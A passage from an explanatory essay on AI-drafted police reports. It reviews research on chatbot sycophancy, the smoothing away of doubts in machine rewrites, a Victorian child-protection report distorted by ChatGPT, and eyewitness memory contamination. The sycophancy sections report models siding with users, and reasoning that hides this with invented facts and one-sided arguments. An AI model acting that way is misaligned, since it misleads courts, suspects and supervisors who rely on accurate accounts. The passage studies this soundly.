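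It is harder still to decide when a perspective is excessive, and Jain and colleagues accept that this depends on a value judgement. In a police report, the officer's perspective is part of what the court wants. "I believed he was reaching for a weapon" is appropriate if the officer did believe it, but "He was reaching for a weapon" presents the belief as fact.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

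The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way companies train chatbots. After a model learns to predict text, people compare pairs of its replies and choose the better one. Developers train a second program to predict those choices, then adjust the model so that its replies get higher scores from that program. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, agreement raises the score, and the model learns to agree more whether or not the user is right.

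Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three collections of human choices and found it, but it was weaker than the explanation suggests. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, users preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8 percent. In the rest, the replies did not differ. In Community Alignment, gathered from annotators in five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8 and 14.3 percent.

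The preference for more agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right, which is harmless. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relations, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. A dispute over who behaved badly in a street encounter is more like those claims than like a factual quiz question.

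Companies also use language models to grade replies, which can add to the pressure to agree with users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a grading rubric for "supportiveness", the rubric rewarded replies that validate the user's views. They trained a small model on 20 such rubrics and, separately, on rubrics for the opposite values. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9 percent with the first set and 36.9 percent with the second. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

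The officers who sign the drafts and the chiefs who buy the software are unlikely to complain about a draft that makes an arrest sound well founded, and the suspect never rates it. Axon plans to derive rules from each department's edits, which could lead Draft One to favor the officer's version if officers regularly cut suspects' explanations and the software treated the cuts as a preference for brevity.

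### Experiments that change only the user's position

The experiment closest to a disputed arrest is in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). The paper uses 60 disputes between neighbours, roommates and colleagues, each with a single set of facts and two accounts of them, one from each party's point of view. The model always received both accounts in full and had to answer in one word whose side it would take. The two versions of each dispute differed only in their labels, so each account was "my side" in one and "their side" in the other. The researchers also swapped the order of the accounts, which made 240 prompts in all.

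Both models tested strongly favoured the user. On average, calling a position "mine" moved GPT-4.1 toward it by 9.34 logits, a logarithmic measure of odds. That is enough to raise a model's support for a position from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B moved by 16.10 logits and favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

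Instructing the models not to be sycophantic worked badly. Qwen still strongly favoured the user, while GPT-4.1 overcorrected and became biased against the user by 5.94 logits. It worked better to show the model the answer of a copy of itself that had received the same dispute with the labels "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 79 percent of the time, but somewhat more often when that answer favoured the user (83 percent) than when it did not (76 percent), so part of the bias remained. In police drafting, the two sides rarely get equal space, so even a model that didn't know which speaker was its user would have more of the officer's account to work with.

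Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, examined how the wording of a user's opinion affects the answer. They took 500 questions from each of three collections, about moral conflicts, the better of two written answers, and public controversies. To each question they added a remark that leaned one way or the other. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

S = log₁₀(p₁ / p₂)

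where p₁ is how often the model takes a position when the remark favours it, and p₂ is how often it takes the same position when the remark opposes it. Suppose a model wrote "he resisted" in 80 of 100 drafts after the officer said that the man had resisted, and in 20 of 100 after the officer said that he had not. The ratio would be 4 and the score about 0.6. A model that ignored the remark would score 0.

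Scores generally rose with the certainty of the remark, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", and commands had the strongest and most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout had to pick the better of two answers, its score under commands rose from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty. At the higher score, the model picked an answer nearly 70 times as often when the command favoured that answer as when the command opposed it. Questions barely changed its score. This is a reason to worry about typed details and revision requests, since an officer is more likely to type "he resisted" than "I think maybe he resisted", and "make it clearer that he was resisting" is a command.

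But the size of the effect varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 0.13 on the moral conflicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user on the public controversies. Telling the models not to be sycophantic was again unreliable and made some of them more so. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success giving the model ten worked examples of considering what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most scores close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the remarks were most certain. They report that the models still responded to real evidence, which a drafting tool would need to do because the details an officer types are often real evidence.

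### Personal context and written-out reasoning

Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave several models this history, or a profile drawn from it, before asking for advice about personal conflicts. Profiles raised agreement sycophancy by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The students also rated the models' explanations of political topics for perspective sycophancy, which rose only when the model could correctly infer their views.

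In a larger test with invented users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34 percent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent for the most open users.

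This is relevant even if a drafting tool keeps no profile of the officer. If an officer explains each decision aloud, as Axon advises, the transcript makes the officer's view of the event very easy to infer. Perspective sycophancy rose among the students when the model could infer their views.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to reduce sycophancy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models several thousand questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and added a user's suggestion that differed from the model's original answer. When Qwen2.5-7B had originally answered a factual question correctly, it switched to the user's wrong answer 38 percent of the time without reasoning and 8 percent with it. The rates for OpenAI's o3-mini were 5 and 1 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often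 with reasoning, 17 percent of the time compared with 8 percent without it.

When a model followed the user despite reasoning through the question, the reasoning sometimes hid this. Feng and colleagues found calculation errors, contradictions and invented facts that supported the user's answer. On questions with no correct answer, they found one-sided arguments that ignored the drawbacks. Such reasoning barely differed from unbiased reasoning in length, grammar and tone.

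All six models were more sycophantic on questions with no correct answer, and a police narrative resembles those questions. A supervisor who read a draft about the invented stop would see a coherent story without the remark about the man's arm, and could not tell from the prose that anything was missing.

### When a reliable source contradicts the user

These experiments mostly set the user's opinion against the model's own judgement. A drafting tool also has a transcript, and an October 2026 experiment suggests that this could matter a good deal. Shapira and colleagues tested two recent OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models normally answered correctly, adding a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models adopted the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible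 source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was only the user's belief. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer, often by a large margin.

An unsupported claim still had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This difference was about as large when the prompt said that only a private grader would read the answer, so it did not depend on the user seeing the reply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a fault in a model's otherwise useful readiness to revise its answers when it receives new information. They think the usual account overstates the role of the user's approval. Training on approval could still have created the habit, which might then persist even when the user won't see the reply.

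If they are right, training a model to be less sycophantic may also make it less willing to accept valid corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted valid corrections from a credible source much less often (27 percent, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5). In two small open models, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of several billion, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept correct information from experts and tools. A drafting model treated the same way might resist an officer's slant but also ignore an officer who correctly pointed out that the speech recognition software had misheard a name.

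A transcript would probably count as a reliable source for the words people spoke. The result of a lookup tool was among the most influential sources in the experiment, and a drafting prompt presumably presents the transcript as the record to work from. If the officer typed that the man gave no explanation, but the transcript contained "my arm doesn't bend that way", a recent model might well keep the remark.

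But even a perfect transcript only records what people said, not whether it was true. "He pulled away from me" is in the transcript too, so the officer is both the user and a speaker in the source the model trusts. In most of their comparisons, Feng and colleagues found that a suggestion from an authority, such as a Stanford professor, swayed models more than one from the user. A model may well treat a police officer as an authority on what happened during an arrest, and a suspect as someone with a reason to lie.

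The transcript contains only two people's claims about the central point, whether the man pulled his arm away. It may contain nothing about many other points, such as the reach for the waistband. In that case, nothing in the transcript directly contradicts the detail the officer typed, so the finding about conflicts between sources and users doesn't apply. It may be right to include the detail, since the officer was there, but the draft shouldn't present it as something the recording established.

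Real transcripts are also less dependable than the sources in the experiment. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested software that describes body camera footage on 27 public British recordings, and their best system credited 27.7 percent of utterances to the wrong speaker. The clips were difficult, mostly from news outlets, and the systems were not police products, so the rate for commercial drafting software may be quite different. An error of this kind can make an officer appear to have a witness, for example if the software credits that officer's words "he pulled away from me" to a second officer.

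### What carries over to police software

The chatbot results apply most directly to officers who use chatbots. These officers type an opinion, may supply no other account of the event, and can keep asking for changes. The agent in Ellis's footnote worked in roughly this way.

The results are a weaker guide to a product with a fixed prompt. An officer who drafts only from a recording can't address the model or argue with it, and the model gets the same instructions for every officer. An instruction to write as the officer may still work like the label "my side" in the disputes experiment, because it identifies whose story the model is writing, but this is an open question. A fixed-prompt product also becomes more like a chatbot when officers type in details. Axon's engineers may have written instructions that limit the effect, but the experiments give little reason to expect that a general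 instruction to be neutral would work.

The output also differs. Christian and Mazor, Bhalla and Gligorić, and Shapira and colleagues all measured one-word or multiple-choice answers, where the model has to pick a side. A narrative can include both the officer's claim and the man's denial, so the model can more easily avoid openly agreeing with the officer. The narrative can also favour the officer in ways a one-word answer can't reveal, through what it leaves out, the order of events and the choice of verbs. These are separate from the general polishing that removes hedges from machine-written text. A good score on factual questions isn't much reassurance either, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with the tendency to validate a user's subjective or moral views.

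Nobody could use these studies to estimate how sycophantic Draft One is, because the models differ too much from one another, several of those tested are old, and Axon's guides do not name the model Draft One now uses.

No one appears to have published a test of any police drafting tool for sycophancy. Mustafa and Husain observe that researchers have judged AI tools for body camera footage by how much officers used them and how much time the tools saved, without checking whether the output was correct. In their own experiment, they count errors but do not examine whom the errors favour. The most direct test would be to run one recording through the software several times with different typed details and compare the drafts. This would require little more than access to the product.

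## Narrative smoothing: lost doubts, gaps and contradictions

Narrative smoothing is turning a broken, uncertain or contradictory account into a fluent one by dropping its doubts, gaps and conflicts. A language model can do this without favouring its user. For example, Draft One would pass a test for sycophancy if it produced the same draft from one recording each time someone changed the typed details, but that draft could still mislead by turning a confused encounter into an orderly story.

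The phrase "narrative smoothing" goes back at least to Donald Spence's *Narrative smoothing and clinical wisdom* (1986). Spence, an American psychoanalyst, had already written a book on the difference between narrative truth and historical truth. Roughly, a story has narrative truth if it is coherent and makes sense of someone's life, and historical truth if it happened. A patient's case history or a police report can be very coherent and still be wrong about what happened.

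Unlike sycophancy, smoothing doesn't depend on who the user is. A model that only smooths would cut "I think" from the suspect's words as readily as from the officer's. Smoothing also differs from invention, because it can mislead without adding anything to the scene. If a witness says "it was maybe a knife, I don't know, it was dark", the sentence "the witness saw a knife" adds no object or person, but it leaves out the witness's doubt. A model does both when it fills a gap in the story with a plausible event.

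Smoothing can favour the officer even when the model has no built-in preference for police accounts. The officer often narrates in full sentences and knows what order of events a report needs. A suspect who is frightened, out of breath or talking over someone else gives an account in pieces. A model that builds its story around the most complete account will therefore usually use the officer's. But smoothing can hurt the officer too. An officer who said "I think he swung at me" may end up signing "he swung at me", and if the video shows otherwise, the statement will look like a lie even though the officer had honestly expressed doubt.

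### From "toward" to "into"

In another invented example, an officer stops a man beside a busy road at night and handcuffs him. Afterwards the officer tells a colleague, "His hand went toward his waistband, I think. I couldn't really see." The colleague asks, "Into it?" The officer, half listening to the radio, answers, "Yeah, hang on." The man says that he was pulling his shirt down. On the way to the draft, this can go wrong in several places:

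1. **Mishearing.** A bus passes, and the speech recognition software turns "I couldn't really see" into "I could really see".
2. **Wrong speaker.** The software credits the colleague's question to the officer and loses the question mark. The transcript now has the officer saying "into it, yeah".
3. **Filling a gap.** Nobody described what the movement looked like. In the text that language models learn from, a hand near a waistband often comes just before a weapon or the fear of one, so "as if reaching for a weapon" is a likely way to continue the sentence.
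4. **Cutting hedges.** A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "maybe". The draft reads better without "I think", and the model leaves it out.
5. **Merging a conflict.** The officer and the man described the movement differently. A sentence such as "he reached into his waistband to adjust his shirt" combines their accounts into one that neither of them gave.

The finished draft might even include the man's account: "I saw him reach into his waistband as if for a weapon. He stated that he was adjusting his shirt."

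Changing "toward" to "into" could matter in court. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police may pat down someone they have lawfully stopped if they reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. Someone who moves a hand toward his waistband may be reaching for a hidden weapon or pulling up his trousers. Reaching into the waistband is harder to explain innocently. If officers later find a bag of pills on the pavement, "into his waistband" also suggests where the pills came from, which could help prove possession.

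Whether police used force reasonably can depend on a movement of a few inches. In *Cruz v. City of Anaheim* (2014), officers shot a man dead after, by their account, he reached for his waistband. The federal appeals court thought the shooting would have been reasonable if he had reached there and clearly unreasonable if he had not made that or some similar gesture. It left the question to a jury.

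Omitting "I couldn't really see" may be worse than changing "toward" to "into". Those words are the officer's own assessment of how good the view was, and without them, a defence lawyer reading the draft has no reason to ask about the street lighting or where the officer was standing.

### Errors that begin in the transcript

The most famous error in an AI-drafted police report is the claim that a Utah officer turned into a frog. The usual version comes from FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, which first ran on 19 December 2025, according to Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*. Sergeant Rick Keel of the Heber City police told the station that the software had picked up Disney's "The Princess and the Frog", which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* repeated this account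 in January 2026.

The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) gives a different version of the frog story. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told it to the city council in late October, before the city's own trial of the software began. He had heard it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In this version, a magic book also appeared and began granting wishes, and the film was something like "Harry Potter". The two articles may describe separate incidents, or one story that changed as people retold it. Neither article reproduces the draft or makes clear which company's software wrote it.

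The mechanism is plausible in either version. Someone in the room can easily tell the film from the incident, but unless the speech recognition software labels some of the words as coming from a television, the language model has to make a single story out of all of them. Sever recalled that the draft joined the incident and the film with "and then", and said that up to that point the report had looked very much as if an officer wrote it.

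The frog did no harm because nobody could believe it. If the television had been showing a crime drama in which someone shouted "drop the knife", the draft might have placed a knife at the scene, and a reader could have believed that.

Ordinary transcription errors probably matter more than the amusing ones. During a trial in Lafayette, Indiana, Axon's Form One, a separate product that fills in the boxes of a report, had trouble getting names and number plates right even when they were clear in the recording, according to officers' emails that Forbes obtained and the technology blog Techdirt quoted. Axon replied that Lafayette had been given early access to an unfinished tool. Names and plates are hard to transcribe because context gives little help in guessing them. Modern speech recognition relies on context to guess ordinary words, which reduces errors, but those that remain tend to fit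 the sentence and are therefore harder to spot.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* that five commercial speech recognition systems got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19 percent for white ones. The technology has improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't describe any product on sale in 2026. Axon says its own studies found no statistically significant difference between races in the completeness, consistency or "word choice severity" of Draft One's output. In April 2024 it promised a fuller report on those studies, but The Park Record could not find one more than a year and a half later. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many recordings Axon tested, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

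Even a word-perfect transcript leaves out how people spoke. EFF, in an article that Techdirt reposted, points out that people say "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening, and asks whether the software would treat this as agreement or even a confession. It raises a similar concern about slang being taken literally. A person listening to the recording could often tell what was meant from pauses and tone of voice. Code Four, a start-up's product that Heber City was testing alongside Draft One, can reportedly track tone and sentiment. This might preserve some hesitation, or it might add a label such as "agitated" that nobody at the scene would have used.

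### How often the doubt disappears

The most detailed measurement of lost doubt comes from medicine. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark, or standard test set, from 1,200 hospital documents: 200 each of six types, including radiology findings, discharge diagnoses and pathology reports. In these they marked 9,184 expressions that show how sure the writer was about a particular finding. In "possible pneumonia", for example, "possible" is the expression and "pneumonia" is the finding. They sorted the expressions into five levels:

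- definitely absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely")
- possible ("cannot exclude")
- impossible to determine ("unclear")
- only something to check ("rule out")

Three models then rewrote the documents: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each wrote a short summary for the next doctor and a plain-language version for the patient. In one condition the prompt only described the task. In the other it also included instructions to add nothing, keep the original meaning and not turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives the range across the three models.

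| Task and prompt | Findings still present | Of these, original certainty kept | Of these, stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, basic prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, told to preserve doubt | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, basic prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to preserve doubt | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the surviving findings into definite statements. They made a finding sound less certain only about 1 to 2 percent of the time. If the errors were random, one would expect more of them to make findings sound less certain.

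Telling the models to preserve doubt helped, especially with summaries, but even the best combination of model and task changed or lost the certainty of more than a third of the findings it kept. The models also dropped many findings entirely. Multiplying the share of findings kept by the share of those that kept the right level of certainty gives 11 to 24 percent with the basic prompt and 16 to 42 percent with the careful one. Not all of this is failure, since a summary is supposed to leave things out, but a reader can't tell which doubts the model left out.

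The models seem able to recognise doubt. In a separate test, Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one expression at a time and asked how certain the writer was, and it chose the right level 78 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the models put brevity and fluency ahead of preserving hedges. All three models lost hedges even at temperature 0, the least random setting, so turning down Axon's "creativity dial" would not by itself prevent the loss.

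These numbers may not apply directly to police reports. About a third of the marked expressions (3,233) are plain denials such as "no" or "denies", which express certainty, so the "two in five" figure measures more than lost hedges. Losing "denies" from a police report would still be a problem. Simple text-matching rules picked out the expressions, and two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 82 percent correct. None of the three models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Doctors also hedge in fairly standard phrases, which a model may preserve more easily than "I dunno, it was like, sort of in his hand".

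Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, had a small model, Qwen2, summarise automatic transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", fell from about 4.6 percent of words in the transcripts to 0.9 percent in the summaries. More formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became slightly more common, but not nearly enough to make up for the loss.

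Words expressing certainty also became rarer in this experiment's summaries. The summaries were flatter than the speakers' own words, not more emphatic, with less emotion and fewer references to time and other people. A police draft could likewise lose the suspect's "I swear to God I didn't touch him" along with the officer's "I think".

Wake and colleagues then had another language model judge whether each video was medically sound. It missed one of the 64 misleading videos when given the full transcripts and 32 when given the summaries. The researchers suspect that the summaries made bad advice look more coherent and authoritative. That may be right, but the model also wrongly flagged six of the ten sound videos from their transcripts and only two from their summaries, so part of the difference is that summaries made it less likely to flag any video, sound or misleading.

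One alternative was to have a model pick out relevant sentences without rewording them. This caused no significant change in hedges. But in the eight videos that one of the researchers checked by hand, the model had missed more than three quarters of the medically relevant sentences, along with any doubts they expressed.

### What happens to a first-person story

A police narrative is also a first-person story, and there is direct evidence of how current models change such stories. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 personal narratives, averaging 244 words. The narratives were Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. Each model rewrote each story three times, once with a prompt to improve it, once with a prompt simply to rewrite it, and once with a prompt to improve it while preserving the author's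 voice, for a total of 2,700 rewrites.

Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style, including word length, variety of vocabulary, contractions and first-person pronouns. When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted all 13 towards polished, less personal prose. The average change was 1.11 standard deviations, and statisticians usually call 0.8 large. The change was almost the same (1.16) when the models were asked for a rewrite with no mention of improvement. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average by 32 percent, to 0.76. The amount of change varied a good deal between models, with GPT-5.4 changing the stories least and Gemini most.

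Some of the other changes could matter in a police report, though word length hardly does. In a further analysis of how the narrators told their stories, van Nuenen found fewer connecting words, such as "because" and "therefore", and fewer plain statements of action or perception, such as "I saw". He also found more abstract nouns, such as "situation", and more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back".

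The legality of a search can depend on the officer's reason for it, so "I searched him because his hand moved" is more useful evidence than "his hand moved, and I searched him". Added hindsight can also mix what the officer knew before the search with what everyone understood by the end of the shift. The instruction to preserve the author's voice brought statements of action almost back to their original level, but causal words were still lost and hindsight was still added.

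In the study, prompts also seemed better at stopping the models from adding things than from removing them. If this holds for police software, "do not invent facts" is easier to enforce than "do not lose the officer's doubts", and a product could do well on the first instruction while failing on the second.

Van Nuenen measured style, not accuracy, and the rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals on an automatic measure. The experiment started from finished stories, while Draft One writes a new narrative from a transcript and has its own instructions about style. But the oral-history transcripts, the closest material in the collection to body camera audio, changed more than the other sources.

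One of van Nuenen's examples is a breathless, misspelt account of a break-up, which GPT-5.4 turned into orderly sentences, changing "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". Nothing in the new version is false, but it sounds like someone describing distress rather than feeling it. If the speaker had been assaulted an hour earlier, her broken sentences might be evidence of her state of mind, or help a reader judge how much weight to put on the details.

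Summaries of longer accounts can lose events as well as tone. For *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), Subbiah, Mian and colleagues had three small open models summarise interviews in which 154 Americans described the chapters of their lives. Psychology researchers who knew the interviews well read eight of them in full and compared them with the summaries. The summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Another summary didn't mention that a woman had been molested as a child, though she had talked about it at length. A third reported that a man's whole life had revolved around addiction, and left out his early success at school and the family problems that came before the addiction.

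Subbiah and colleagues think the abuse may have disappeared because safety training teaches models to avoid disturbing content. Such omissions would be a serious fault in police software, since reports of violent and sexual crimes consist largely of disturbing content. The summaries also leaned towards uplifting themes, especially resilience, family and personal growth. The prompt probably encouraged this because it included a question about how the person found meaning in life, which a police prompt presumably does not.

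The errors didn't always make people look better. A Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and one summary turned this into a "hatred for white people". In a police report, changing a statement about experience into one about attitude could supply a motive. The psychologists identified racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees' stories. That is a reason for concern, but eight interviews are too few to show how often it happens. Across all 154 interviews, many of the differences the researchers measured between groups were statistically significant but small.

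### The doll in the court report

A distortion of this kind reached a court in Victoria, Australia. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes the case of a young child whose parents had been charged in relation to sexual offences. A child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court, which relies on such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and whether the child should go into care.

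Child protection staff had received a report that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The court report listed the doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided to support the child's development. OVIC concluded that the use of ChatGPT had the effect of downplaying the harm or risk to the child.

The doll was real, but the draft described it the way reports about families usually describe toys, as a sign of good parenting. That was the most likely continuation, and it was badly wrong here. How much of the error was ChatGPT's fault depends on what the worker typed. If the prompt mentioned the doll only as a toy, it left out the fact that mattered.

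Sycophancy does not obviously explain the error, which worked against the author. Child protection staff apply to the court when they believe that a child may not be safe, and this draft made the home sound safer. Unless the worker had typed in a favourable view of the parents, the model wasn't following its user's position. A police report could also make a home sound safer than it is, for instance by calling a controlling husband "supportive" when he answers every question for his wife.

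A legal officer noticed problems with the report about a week after it went to the court, but the problems did not change any decision about the child. The department accepted that it had breached privacy rules, but maintained that the investigation had not found any staff using such tools to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found, on the balance of probabilities, that staff had done so. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. OVIC's general guidance for public bodies, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), still cites the case.

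The court report may not have been the only such document. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 percent, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit, it found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft documents. The signs in the court report included awkward sentences and language that didn't match staff training, and a newer model would probably leave fewer such signs.

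## Memory contamination: what research on witnesses and officers shows

An officer who reads "he reached into his waistband" in a draft can correct "into" to "toward" only if the officer still remembers the movement that way. If reading the draft has altered that memory, the officer won't notice the error. Psychologists have studied such alterations for half a century, first in ordinary witnesses and later in police officers who talked to colleagues or watched their own video before giving an account.

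### How later information enters a memory

Psychologists generally describe remembering as reconstruction, though many people think of it as replaying a recording. A person puts an account together from what they noticed at the time, what they know about such events in general, and what they have learned since, and all of it can feel equally like memory.

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer gave the best-known demonstration in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. Students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other estimated 40.5 miles per hour on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

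Those estimates alone don't show that anyone's memory changed, since a student hesitating between 30 and 40 might have been swayed by the verb. In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a crash and were asked a week later whether they had seen any broken glass, which the film did not show. Of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" the week before, 16 said yes and 34 correctly said no. Only 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" said yes, as did 6 of the 50 who had not been asked to estimate the speed. Loftus and Palmer thought the wording had merged with what the students saw.

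The misinformation effect occurs when people encounter misleading information about an event afterwards and then report that information as their own memory. According to *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), hundreds of experiments have tested this in the same way. Participants watch an event, encounter a false detail in a question or in someone else's account, and then try to recall what they saw. Some remember a thief's green jacket as brown, or remember a gun when the thief had none.

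A common reason is source confusion, in which a person wrongly believes they saw a detail that they read or heard about after the event. They may remember the detail clearly, so asking "are you sure?" doesn't necessarily help.

Several of the conditions that make people more susceptible to misinformation are common in police work. The effect grows as the original memory fades, because people become less likely to notice that the new detail doesn't fit. Loftus and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who were short of sleep when they watched a crime formed more false memories of it. In another, misinformation led some military personnel to identify the wrong interrogator after a harsh 30-minute interrogation in a training exercise, so training and experience evidently don't make people immune.

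*The impact of internal and external influences on memory* (Battista, Curci and colleagues, 2024) also summarises recent experiments in which people were more likely to report a false detail if they had met it repeatedly. The number of sources made no difference. An officer who rereads a report before testifying meets the same details again from the same source.

Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. Suppose a witness sees a hammer and later reads about a screwdriver. Asked to choose between the two, many people pick the screwdriver. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) instead offered a hammer and a wrench, and people who had read about the screwdriver chose correctly about as often as people who had not, so the misinformation had apparently not erased their memory of the hammer. Of the people who pick the screwdriver in the first test, some probably never noticed the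 tool and rely on the text, while others remember both and trust the text. Later experiments with the hammer-and-wrench kind of test found some damage to the original memory, but generally not much. This matters in a criminal case because a good interviewer may be able to recover a memory that still exists but cannot help a witness recall a tool they never noticed.

### Witnesses who talk to each other

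Other people are an especially persuasive source of misinformation. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (*Memory conformity*, 2003) showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same event, each with details the other lacked. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen before each person took a memory test alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71 percent reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner. Adults aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30.

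The videos showed the event from different angles, so the borrowed details were not false; the partner had seen them. But a detective who collected both statements would count two witnesses to something that only one of them saw. According to Hope and Gabbert in *Memory at the Sharp End*, 60 percent of the participants in this experiment said someone was guilty of a crime they had not seen themselves.

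Hope and Gabbert give three reasons why people adopt someone else's version. They may want to avoid an awkward disagreement, or they may think the other person is more likely to be right. In both cases they still have their own memory and could report it if asked in the right way. The third reason is source confusion, in which people mistake what they heard from someone else for something they saw. When participants in a follow-up experiment were asked where each detail came from, they wrongly attributed about half of the borrowed details to the video. People are most inclined to defer when their own memory is weak and the other source seems credible. The person who mentions a detail first also tends to have more influence.

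Real investigations have gone wrong after witnesses talked to each other. Three employees of a hire company dealt with Timothy McVeigh when he rented the truck for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. At first only one remembered an accomplice, but after they talked, the other two did as well. Investigators then spent a lot of effort looking for a man who apparently didn't exist. After Sweden's foreign minister was murdered in 2003, police kept the witnesses together in one room so they wouldn't leave. One told the others that the attacker wore a camouflage jacket, and several then described it to the police. The police included the jacket in a national alert, but surveillance footage showed the attacker in a grey hooded sweatshirt.

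Warnings help, but not reliably. A 2014 meta-analysis of 25 studies, which both reviews cite, found that telling people afterwards that they might have encountered misinformation cut its effect on their memory by about half on average. The warning eliminated the effect in some studies and did nothing in others. Warnings about a specific detail work much better than general ones, but they require someone to know which detail is wrong.

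### How interviewers try to protect the first account

Modern investigative interviewing applies these findings fairly directly. Police should separate witnesses and interview them soon. The interviewer should let the witness give a free account before asking anything specific, then ask open questions such as "What did he do with his hands?" A leading question such as "Did he reach into his waistband?" supplies a movement, a direction and a place, and a witness who says yes may later remember all three.

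The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the best-known method, the cognitive interview, in the 1980s. Police forces use different versions, but an interview usually goes roughly like this:

1. The interviewer puts the witness at ease and explains that the witness will do most of the talking. The witness should mention everything, including partial or seemingly trivial details, but should not guess.
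2. The witness mentally returns to the scene and thinks about where they were standing, the light, the sounds and how they felt.
3. The witness tells the whole story without interruption.
4. The interviewer asks open questions about things the witness has already mentioned.
5. The witness tries to remember again by another route, for instance by working backwards from the end.
6. The interviewer goes over the account with the witness, who can correct it or add to it.

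In 2010, Memon, Meissner and Fraser reviewed 25 years of experiments and found that the cognitive interview produced many more correct details than ordinary interviews, along with a small increase in errors.

It also takes time and a trained interviewer, and a major incident may have 50 witnesses. For such cases Gabbert, Hope and Fisher designed the self-administered interview, a booklet that witnesses complete on their own. It begins by explaining what the witness should do and why it matters. The witness then pictures the scene and writes down everything they remember without guessing. Next, they describe the people involved in full, sketch where everyone was, and add details that witnesses tend to leave out, such as vehicles, other bystanders, lighting and anything that blocked the view.

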